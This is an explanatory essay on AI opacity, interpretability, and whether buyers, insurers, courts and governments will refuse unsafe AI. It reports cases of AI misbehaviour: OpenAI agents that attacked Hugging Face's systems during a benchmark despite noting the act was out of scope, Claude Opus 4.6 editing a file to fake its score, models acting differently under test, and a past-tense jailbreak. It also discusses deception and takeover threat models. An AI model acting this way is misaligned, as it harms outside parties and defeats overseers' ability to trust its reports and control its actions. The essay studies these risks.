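# Whether markets and governments will refuse powerful AI that nobody can explain or control

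## What it means that an AI system cannot be explained or controlled

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when people can test its outputs but cannot explain its inner workings well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is opaque in this sense, even to its developer. Some people expect companies and governments to refuse powerful systems that they can neither understand nor control, so that developers will have to make their systems safe in order to sell or use them. Whether this happens depends on the demand for safety, meaning the willingness of buyers, insurers, courts, regulators and states to pay for safety, to require it, or to refuse a system that lacks it. It also depends on which defect they object to, because the complaint that nobody understands or controls AI covers several.

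### How developers train a neural network

In ordinary software a programmer writes instructions, and if the program misbehaves, another programmer can look for the faulty line. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, has no such lines. It consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and the strength of each connection is itself a number, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. Developers feed the network examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Working through billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or sometimes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer rewards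 outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. The result is a file of billions or trillions of weights.

Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they don't specify what the network learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, points out. They find that out afterwards. In Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the process to growing something. The developer can look up any weight in the network, but a single weight means almost nothing on its own because the network spreads each piece of information over many units. Measuring behaviour is easy by comparison, since the developer can set the model ten thousand questions and count the right answers.

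An AI system's answer can be easy to check even when its method is hard to explain. Anyone can check that Anthropic's model Claude gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, but the company's researchers had to trace activity inside the network to find out how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. Nobody had programmed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's description of how it works may therefore not match its actual computation. Anthropic acknowledges that its new models are inscrutable to their developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same in a 2025 essay on interpretability.

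### Explanation, prediction and control

People who say "we don't understand it" about an AI system can mean three different things. They can mean that nobody can explain which computations led from a given input to a given output, that nobody can predict how the system will behave in situations unlike those in which people have tried it, or that nobody can control it, meaning reliably correct or stop it.

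Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows the problem of prediction on its own. Researchers trained an AI agent in a game where a coin always lay in the same place, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Go to the coin" and "go to that place" had earned exactly the same score during training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which one the agent had learned.

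AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, can be controlled but not explained. Even strong players struggle to state the reasons for some of its moves. To teach grandmasters its ideas, the DeepMind researcher Been Kim had them solve board positions without verbal explanation, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). The players got better at the puzzles, though it is hard to tell how complete their understanding became. Yet a user can predict what matters about the program. The software around the network offers it only legal moves, so even in a position nobody has seen before it will make a legal move, and usually a strong one. The worst it can do is lose a game, and a user can stop it by closing the program.

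An incident in July 2026 showed all three defects. OpenAI had given a coding benchmark to a group of agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Instead of solving it, they attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios quotes one agent's reasoning text: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agent concluded that the group should continue. The task did not call for an attack on another company and gave no warning of one. Control also failed, because the agent went past a limit stated in its own reasoning text. The failure of explanation is the least clear of the three. Investigators had unusually frank text to read, but the addition example gives a reason not to treat such text as a record of the computation. There was also so much evidence that the outside investigators left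 much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Such behaviour is misaligned, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. It falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI was still able to slow its most advanced training while it strengthened security.

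Control also depends on where people deploy a system. The same model is easier to stop in a customer-service window than in a cloud computing account where it can start new machines and run code. An explanation and an off switch are different products for a buyer, because a better explanation does not automatically bring better control. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can locate the part of a network that produces a behaviour, confirm it by experiment, and still fail to change the behaviour reliably, partly because other parts of the network can take over its function.

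### Testing from outside and inspecting inside

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013) summarised a common view at the time, that testing a system from outside, or black-box testing, gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and that being able to inspect it as well makes further methods available. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) But the AI methods that perform best tend to be the hardest to inspect. A reviewer can follow a decision tree branch by branch or examine the written logical rules that some systems reason with, but finds only weights in a neural network. Rule-based systems can sometimes also be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification. Engineers have applied such proofs to flight control software, rail control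 and pacemakers.

Testing is not enough on its own, mostly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of twenty words, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. This hardly matters when untested inputs resemble tested ones, but sometimes they don't. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite work in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

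Not everyone accepted that inspection adds much. In the online discussion of Muehlhauser's post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter held that reviewers who see the source code do worse, because they infer its purpose from comments and variable names and so test less. Another gave quicksort, a standard sorting method, as a counterexample. It typically sorts *n* items in a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, but for rare arrangements the number grows with *n*². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. A tester who times the program on a thousand random lists will probably see only the fast case, while an attacker who reads the code can construct the slow one. The sceptic replied that a serious tester would not pick lists at random, which is fair for quicksort, but conceded that nobody knows how to test a complex and novel system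 properly from outside. That concession applies to frontier models, which are both complex and novel.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that inspection has limits. A proof covers only the conditions that whoever wrote the specification thought of, and it takes so much work that engineers usually reserve it for the critical parts of a program. He also left open how transparency changes with scale. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to read, but it is much less clear that a system of 100,000 is. And he asked how much of a system's opacity comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. Both questions have come up again in the current debate about neural networks.

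### How much of a frontier model people can explain

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does. It has made real progress, from a low base. The tracing method behind the addition example captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the method's results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

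Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer technique that reads more, and faster. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Listing the active patterns gives a set of words that the model may never write. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model showed the pattern for "spider" before it answered 8. When the researchers swapped in the pattern for "ant", it answered 6, so the pattern helped produce the answer. The technique also has practical uses. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model faked a performance score by editing the file that held it, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures.

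These patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. That figure somewhat understates their importance, since the model's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero when the researchers removed them. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of text, and Anthropic calls it imperfect.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that much of the supposed opacity comes from bad tools. Muehlhauser's question about the user interface raises much the same point. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons, the network's basic units, in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural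 Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a comparable share of around 90% from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent open model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely and changes little in the larger picture. A list of what neurons respond to is something like a list of the words in a contract, which doesn't show what the contract requires. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. For anyone who has to rely on a system, this seems more important than the loose definition, because they need to know what the parts do in combination, including combinations nobody has seen yet.

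There are also reasons to distrust explanations that look good. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks whose weights are still random and which have learned nothing to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives every existing technique a score of zero on the strictest standard its author could devise, which requires the mechanism researchers find to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. One of the more detailed methods already needs thousands of hours of chip time for a model of nine billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues judge it intractable for frontier models. Some critics doubt that the aim makes sense at all. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation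 short enough for a person to grasp.

No single percentage can describe how much of a model people can explain, because labelled neurons, readable activity and traced computations are different quantities. Researchers can now often say something true and useful about why a frontier model gave a particular output, and can sometimes catch it cheating, but they cannot certify that it contains nothing dangerous. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, an inspection covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, but there may be one in the other 70%.

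### Who can refuse a system, and where

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and how much say outsiders have depends heavily on the form it takes. A developer may sell a system as a finished product or as a service on which other firms build. A customer may then use it with permissions and for purposes that the developer did not choose. The developer may also use its own model internally, before or without releasing it, for instance to write code or to help with research on the next model. Internal use requires no sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a benchmark rather than a customer's order.

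Bengio and colleagues list a dozen kinds of participants in managing AI risk, including auditors, standards organisations and affected communities. Most can advise or object, while a smaller group can withhold something that a developer or user needs.

| Party | How it can refuse | What its refusal reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Decline to buy, cancel, or restrict what the system may do | Sales and their own use |
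| Insurers | Decline to cover harm from AI, or charge more for it | Customers and developers that need cover |
| Courts | Award damages or order a party to stop | Any deployment that someone brings before them |
| Regulators and legislatures | Forbid a system or attach conditions to it | Whatever deployment the law covers |
| Armed forces and government agencies | Decline to procure a system or to use it for a task | Sales to them and their own use |
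| Developers | Hold back a release, delay training, or end internal use | All deployment of models that they have not released for download |

When customers refuse an AI system, the company loses revenue, but this affects its internal use of AI only indirectly. Courts and regulators can act on internal use once they learn of it, but Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about the systems that AI companies deploy only internally. Those systems are also more capable than the ones on sale.

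## The argument that unsafe AI will not be bought or allowed

People who expect the demand for safety to keep dangerous AI out of use seldom set out how it would do so. Their arguments differ, but all of them need roughly the same five things to happen:

1. Noticing: people with some influence over a system recognise that it is dangerous.
2. Refusal: they decline to buy or permit it, or they set conditions.
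3. Response: the developer works on safety, instead of finding a less demanding customer or keeping the system for internal use.
4. Repair: that work makes the system safe, and does not just make it look safe.
5. Timing: all this happens before the system does harm that nobody can undo.

The argument requires all five steps to happen, which is less likely than any one of them happening. If each step has a 90% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%, and at 80% each it drops to 33%. If a step fails, disaster may still be avoided because the system turns out to be harmless or the developer took care for its own reasons, but the demand for safety would not be the cause.

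### Chatbots that developers had to withdraw

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the commercial version of the argument in Vox in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Belfield's *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) starts from the premise that a developer earns nothing from a model it has had to take down. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. In its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. ChatGPT had already passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it.

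Other companies had done worse than OpenAI. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, 16 hours after release, because it was posting racist messages. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days in November 2022 because it invented academic papers. Belfield advised developers to copy OpenAI by filtering the training data, rewarding the model for refusing the right requests for the right reasons, offering it only through an interface that allows monitoring, and paying for moderation.

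The faults in these cases were very easy to notice. Anyone could read Tay's messages, and a scientist could look up Galactica's references. An agent that behaves well until it meets an unusual task has no such visible fault, so how quickly Meta and Microsoft acted is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice the problem in such an agent.

Belfield's own example of Bing also shows how mild a refusal can be. In early 2023 Microsoft's search chatbot, known as Sydney, told a journalist that it loved him and then produced threats. Microsoft had built it on GPT-4, the model Belfield presented as the safe one, and had reportedly launched it against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited the number of messages in a conversation and stopped it answering questions about itself. The behaviour became rarer, but its cause remained unexplained. Refusal came too late for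 Meta's LLaMA, because nobody could take the model down once Meta had released the weights and they had spread to the message board 4chan.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that other developers would leave out some of the safety limits his company had built in (Mollman, 2023). If they do, a customer who dislikes the limits can buy from them instead, and the careful developer loses the sale.

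It is also hard to say how much of the six months was spent on safety. Fortune (2023) described the period as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, and a chatbot that invents fewer facts is a better product whether or not anyone fears it. On a Lawfare podcast, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, distinguished "brand safety", which protects a company's reputation, from preventing a powerful technology from doing real harm. Most of Belfield's examples concern brand safety. The objection to the repair step is therefore that the developer responded and improved the product, but perhaps not in the respect that matters most.

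The commercial case has since gained some support. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win business from large companies. So some buyers prefer a careful developer, though it isn't clear which kinds of safety they are paying for.

### A system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, expected resistance to unsafe AI to come less from customers than from the rest of society. In a 2023 essay, he advised anyone hoping to win the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to solve alignment first. He asked whether anyone would let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and invited readers to imagine an application to approve a drug with that risk.

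According to a footnote, it is enough that people widely believe the chance is 10%. The whole argument depends on this qualification, because people are deterred by the risk they perceive, not the actual risk. They would release a dangerous system they thought harmless, and might hold back a harmless one that frightened them.

Covid was his example of how such a belief could spread. In February 2020 he and others despaired that society was ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He thought people who pictured AGI as today's world with one very powerful model added made the same mistake of overlooking how society would react. As AI improved, he expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of a system designing a bioweapon or copying itself across the internet. The press, employees, boards and the national security establishment would then put pressure on developers.

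Aschenbrenner did not expect this pressure to be competent. He thought the reaction would probably be a "dumpster-fire" and might be totally ineffectual, so the prospect did not fully reassure him. But his advice to developers holds even if the reaction is clumsy, because a convincing alignment solution is worth a great deal of money if there is even a 50% chance that society will block a system without one. A clumsy reaction might also be too cautious. Aschenbrenner doubted that the public would accept "probably not" as an answer to whether a superhuman system would go haywire.

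The step in this argument where the public notices misalignment is in tension with his reason for thinking alignment is hard. Current training relies on people judging a model's outputs, and he pointed out that nobody can reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. But if supervisors inside the company can't see that such a system is misaligned, the public probably can't either. The alarm would have to come from weaker systems, or from experts arguing about systems that seem to work well.

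*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake beforehand. An early disaster would therefore almost have to come from a much less capable AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it and speed up development. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better one to defend against pandemics.

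The comparison with Covid is also imperfect, because by March 2020 the deaths were obvious and no company's revenue depended on spreading the virus. The lockdowns also began after the virus had spread around the world. They could still save lives because each infection avoided helped, whereas reacting late to an AI system that has escaped human control might achieve nothing.

Some readers of the essay objected that companies would solve the safety problems that blocked sales and neglect the more speculative ones. Another reader defended Aschenbrenner by saying that he was counting on governments and the public, not on buyers. The disagreement is then about how soon governments will recognize the risk and how good their tests for misalignment will be by then. Aschenbrenner himself noted that the response could fall short if alignment methods become a competitive advantage, because the developer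 that finds them may keep them secret, leaving the least careful developers without them.

### Developers who correct their own mistakes

Rohin Shah put less weight on outsiders than either of them. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he told interviewers that he saw about a 90% chance of avoiding extinction from misaligned AI, even without further intervention by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and did much of the early work on AI risk. According to the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the figure was extremely rough, did not account for other researchers' opinions, and covered only AI systems working against humans, not misuse or other dangers. It also assumed that existing safety research and conscientious AI researchers would remain. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened this to a 90% chance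 that AI systems "will be safe", a much stronger claim than Shah had made.

His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the causes. He also thought that almost any route to extinction by AI involved deception, since people would switch off a system that was openly working against them. He would be surprised if an AI carried out a fatal deception before anyone had caught an AI deceiving people. Developers would also have a strong incentive to act on what they found, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

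Shah cited fairness as evidence that researchers fix the causes of problems. Someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. But he added that nobody had stopped deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports the claim that people notice safety problems and respond to them, but counts against the claim that they refuse to use unsafe systems. It also doesn't show whether the research removed the unfairness. Repairing a system while it is in use is reasonable when its failures are limited and people can correct them afterwards, but this is a poor precedent for a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

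One of the interviewers, Asya Bergal, asked what would happen if people failed to recognise that something was wrong. Researchers might mistake a deception for a reaction to an unfamiliar input, patch it and deploy a larger model. Shah found this strange but admitted he had no particular argument against it. He also described a case without deception, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems that do the work better. They never have an obvious reason to refuse, and they end up with little say in how the economy runs.

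Shah's estimate depended heavily on the speed of progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted that number even less than the first. He said historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies might change his mind.

In a 2026 interview, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and still expected many problems to appear in advance. He was more cautious about deception than he had been in 2019. He said AI systems will at some point become powerful enough to take over, and safety methods have to keep working past that point, even on a system that behaves well until it gets there. He did not take the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about future ones, because people can still supervise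 current models.

Shah recommended that outsiders model an AI company as apathetic about safety, not hostile to it. He said DeepMind cares about safety, but a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can interfere with any of them, so the company can do only a few things for safety at a time. His team advises on launches but cannot veto them. He also complained that outsiders sometimes demand mainly that a company show its commitment, and that meeting these demands takes effort away from work that would make its systems safer. He would prefer expert auditors with access to the details. A company can therefore respond to a demand for safety without fixing the problem, if the people making the demand ask for the wrong thing.

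Refusing to buy or allow unsafe AI would do less about two other problems Shah raises in the interview. He thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company that developed it, where it has many permissions, than in a customer's hands, and tests before public release do little to prevent that. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, he expects safety research to speed up too but is much less sure about governance. Regulators could then be reviewing last year's model while the developer used one several generations newer.

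### Explanation as a selling point

Shah and Aschenbrenner were thinking mostly about danger. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) adds a commercial reason to look inside models, which applies even if no one fears them. Many high-stakes financial and safety-critical businesses do not use AI models because developers can't fully set limits on the models' behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Mortgage lenders face a legal obstacle because they must be able to explain their decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in interpretability too.

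VentureBeat applied the argument to banks that have to explain loan refusals to customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* extended it to national security, where better interpretability could help governments deploy advanced systems safely. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that distrust was the primary barrier to AI adoption, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said people don't understand how the systems operate and don't feel they can rely on them.

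Amodei's version has an advantage over the others because the refusal it describes has already happened. A lender that is not allowed to use an unexplained model goes without it, and nobody has to persuade the lender that AI is dangerous. But the lender can get what it needs without anyone explaining a frontier model. It could use the kind of narrow, well-tested tool that Aguirre proposed, or keep a simple scoring formula for its decisions and use a frontier model for everything else. Developers can also grow large by selling for uses where nobody asks for explanations, so the lost sales may not be enough to change how they build.

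A mortgage applicant wants to know which facts about income or debt decided the case, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the model has a tendency to deceive that has not shown itself yet. Money spent on explaining loan decisions may help researchers detect deception, since both tasks need tools for tracing what a model computes, but a product can satisfy a lender without being able to detect deception. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei offered Anthropic's early interpretability research as a sign of the company's commitment because it had little or no commercial value. This implies that something other than customer demand paid for the research, at least at the beginning.

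Amodei's own dates also cast doubt on the timing step. In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Meeting Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 would roughly close that gap, but Amodei's bet was on slower progress. He did not assume that customers would wait. To gain time, he proposed export controls on chips, which might give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China. They could use part of that lead to work on safety. He thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible without such a lead.

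### Whether leaders would act on a warning

In 2013, ten years before the essays by Belfield and Aschenbrenner, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elites, meaning its most powerful decision-makers, would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine". He sketched a case for hope, crediting its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. The case was that if visible signals came before advanced AI, elites would probably take safety measures, and those measures would probably work. Selfish people would have a clearer motive to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent climate change. Observers could chart how well AI systems improve themselves, and early AI systems could help make later ones safer.

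Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument and doubted three of its steps. He saw more than a 10% chance that no visible signals would come first, leaving elites nothing to notice. He thought that noticing might not lead to refusal, because elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He also expected whatever safety measures they took to be insufficient to fix the problem. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not", though he said the opinions he had collected there were neither representative nor strong evidence.

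The claim about selfishness was the most sharply disputed. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, argued that nobody profits if an AI escapes control and kills everyone, so all sides have a reason to solve the problem together. Shah made much the same point six years later. A commenter replied to Muehlhauser that the incentives were exactly as bad as with climate change, because whoever holds back loses money, pride or the chance to be first, while the harm from going ahead falls on the whole world.

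The economist James Miller went further and suggested that the threat of extinction could make investors bolder. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of winning $500 and a 90% chance of losing $100. On average it loses $40. But if the world ends whenever the bet loses, the lost $100 no longer matters, and the bet looks worth making because only the possible win counts. This argument works only if the bettor can't affect the odds. It may describe someone buying a few shares in an AI company, but the head of that company can change the chance of disaster, so Salamon's point has more force for that person. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme, without explaining why.

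Miller also described a race between countries. The United States and China might both prefer that everyone go slowly, yet each would be tempted to hurry if the other went slowly and afraid not to if the other hurried. Both governments could recognize the danger and still build the systems, because each would fear the other's system more than its own.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reason for optimism in Muehlhauser's collection. He expected each control problem to follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. While control was inadequate, people would have about as much incentive to improve it as to make their systems more capable, and that incentive would grow as control got worse. This would give people reason to refuse unsafe systems and time to fix them, provided that the methods they learn on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. A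 commenter on Muehlhauser's original question thought they might not, because rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions can govern an AI about as intelligent as a person but may fail with one far more intelligent. By then, their earlier success would have reassured everybody. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to try at the last minute to slow AI down and find methods of control that scale, probably too late to make a difference.

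## What the economics of product safety predicts

Belfield and Amodei both assumed that a developer loses sales if its AI system is unsafe or unreliable. Economists have studied for decades when this happens with ordinary products, and have concluded that it depends mainly on what buyers can learn about a product and who gets hurt when it fails. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, applied this work to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

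### How customers make a seller pay for safety

Customers who know how safe a product is, and who prefer safer ones, will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. A seller that disappoints them also loses its reputation, and with it their future purchases. Suppose a software company earns $100 a year from each customer and could make a one-time saving of $250 per customer by skipping safety tests. If customers are sure to find out and leave at once, skipping the tests is profitable only if they would otherwise have stayed for less than two and a half years. If there is only a one in five chance that they find out, it is profitable if they would otherwise have stayed for less than twelve and a half years.

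Customers can therefore make a seller invest in safety if two conditions hold. First, they must be able to judge how safe the product is, either before they buy it or soon enough afterwards to switch to a competitor. Second, the harm must fall on them, because people seldom give up a useful product to protect strangers. Askell and colleagues add that the seller needs accurate information too. If it overestimates how safe its product is, it will spend too little on safety even when its customers would pay for more.

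### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen when only the seller knows how good a product is. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. In his model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000.

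Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car sells at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their car at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth only ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys a car.

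Customers have not abandoned AI. They can see whether a model writes working code or a decent letter, and they pay for that. But Akerlof's reasoning still applies to the qualities they cannot see. If a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one look the same, customers will pay the same for both, and the careful developer earns nothing extra for its care. Any trust in AI that this care builds mostly benefits developers in general, including careless competitors.

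Unlike the used-car owner in Akerlof's model, the developer of an opaque system doesn't fully know what it is selling. Shared ignorance doesn't prevent a sale in the model, because buyers and sellers with the same estimate of quality trade at a price that reflects it. In practice, developers fall between these two cases. They can't predict everything their models will do, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, they know which data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves.

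Akerlof also described how markets cope with the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A licence shows that a doctor or barber has reached a certain standard. A brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying from a company that has let them down, and a company that puts an old name on a new product stakes its reputation on it. AI developers have brands too, but customers can punish them only for faults that come to light.

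Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Car repairs are a standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that customers still worry after a repair that they may have paid for work they didn't need or that the mechanic never did. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists software provision among the prime examples, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

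An AI system is partly a credence good. A customer soon finds out whether it is fast and useful, but may never find out whether it would deceive its users in some rare situation. After 10,000 uses without a serious failure, a customer still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the system fails seriously about once in 3,300 uses. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would have about 300 serious failures daily. The customer also learns little from those 10,000 uses about how the system would behave in different kinds of situations.

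### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope with this kind of market. Its 330 participants judged whether images showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

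Some groups got no information about the systems. They found out after every round whether the answer had been right, but learned surprisingly little from this feedback. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and used AI too little, but underestimated it when there were many and used AI too much.

Other groups saw an accuracy label on which all the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the lemons. The label didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid lemons. When six of the ten systems were lemons, this roughly offset the effect of having six lemons instead of three. With nine lemons, the label made no significant difference to earnings. Participants facing nine lemons with the accuracy label or no label still delegated about a third of their decisions to AI, although they would have done better on their own. Another group could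 identify the single good system with certainty, yet used it for only 58% of decisions.

The results suggest that buyers react to bad quality, but too weakly to keep bad systems out of use. It is hard to say how far this carries over to real purchases. The researchers renewed the pool of systems after every round, so no system could earn a reputation. A company choosing software also has more time and expertise than someone answering questions online. On the other hand, participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, while someone worried about a model's hidden tendencies gets no such feedback.

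### Why developers with safe systems do not simply prove it

In theory, sellers should solve the problem themselves by disclosing how good their products are. The best seller gains by disclosing. Buyers then assume that the sellers who stay silent are worse on average, so the second-best seller also gains by disclosing, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if buyers can verify the claims and disclosure costs little.

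Erlei and colleagues note that sellers often publish what flatters them, delay or bury the rest, or make the information too complicated to use. An AI developer can similarly choose which benchmarks to report. If the system is opaque, even an honest developer can't prove that a dangerous tendency is absent. Outside checks have worked better for simpler products. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their hygiene improved and customers moved to the cleaner ones. But nobody can yet inspect a frontier model as reliably as an inspector can check a kitchen.

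Making sellers answer for the results may help when buyers can't judge quality. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models acted as both customers and expert sellers of a credence good. In one-off dealings between these agents, the market worked only under a liability rule. Without it, selling agents always cheated unless their instructions made them care about others, and buying agents stayed away. Human markets did better than AI markets without liability, apparently because people are less consistently selfish, but did worse with it.

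### Harm that falls on other people

A customer who fully understands a risk may still accept it if somebody else would suffer the harm. Harm to people outside a transaction is an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault, which could endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Car buyers share that danger, so their demand for good brakes also protects pedestrians. With some AI products, the buyer is not exposed to the harm at all. If a court buys biased software to help decide which defendants to release before trial, the defendants suffer and the court may not notice.

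Katja Grace applied the argument to the extreme case in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers have bad aims of their own and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to such systems, and cares about this. But using an AI lawyer for a single case adds almost nothing to the problem, and a human lawyer would cost $9,900 more, so the client hires the AI.

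A better explanation of the system would not change this decision, since the client already believes it is dangerous. If a million clients reason the same way, their combined choices may bring about something none of them wants. The same client could sensibly vote for a law against AI lawyers. The law would also cost this client $9,900, but it would stop everyone else from using AI lawyers too. People's purchases are therefore a poor guide to what they would accept from a government.

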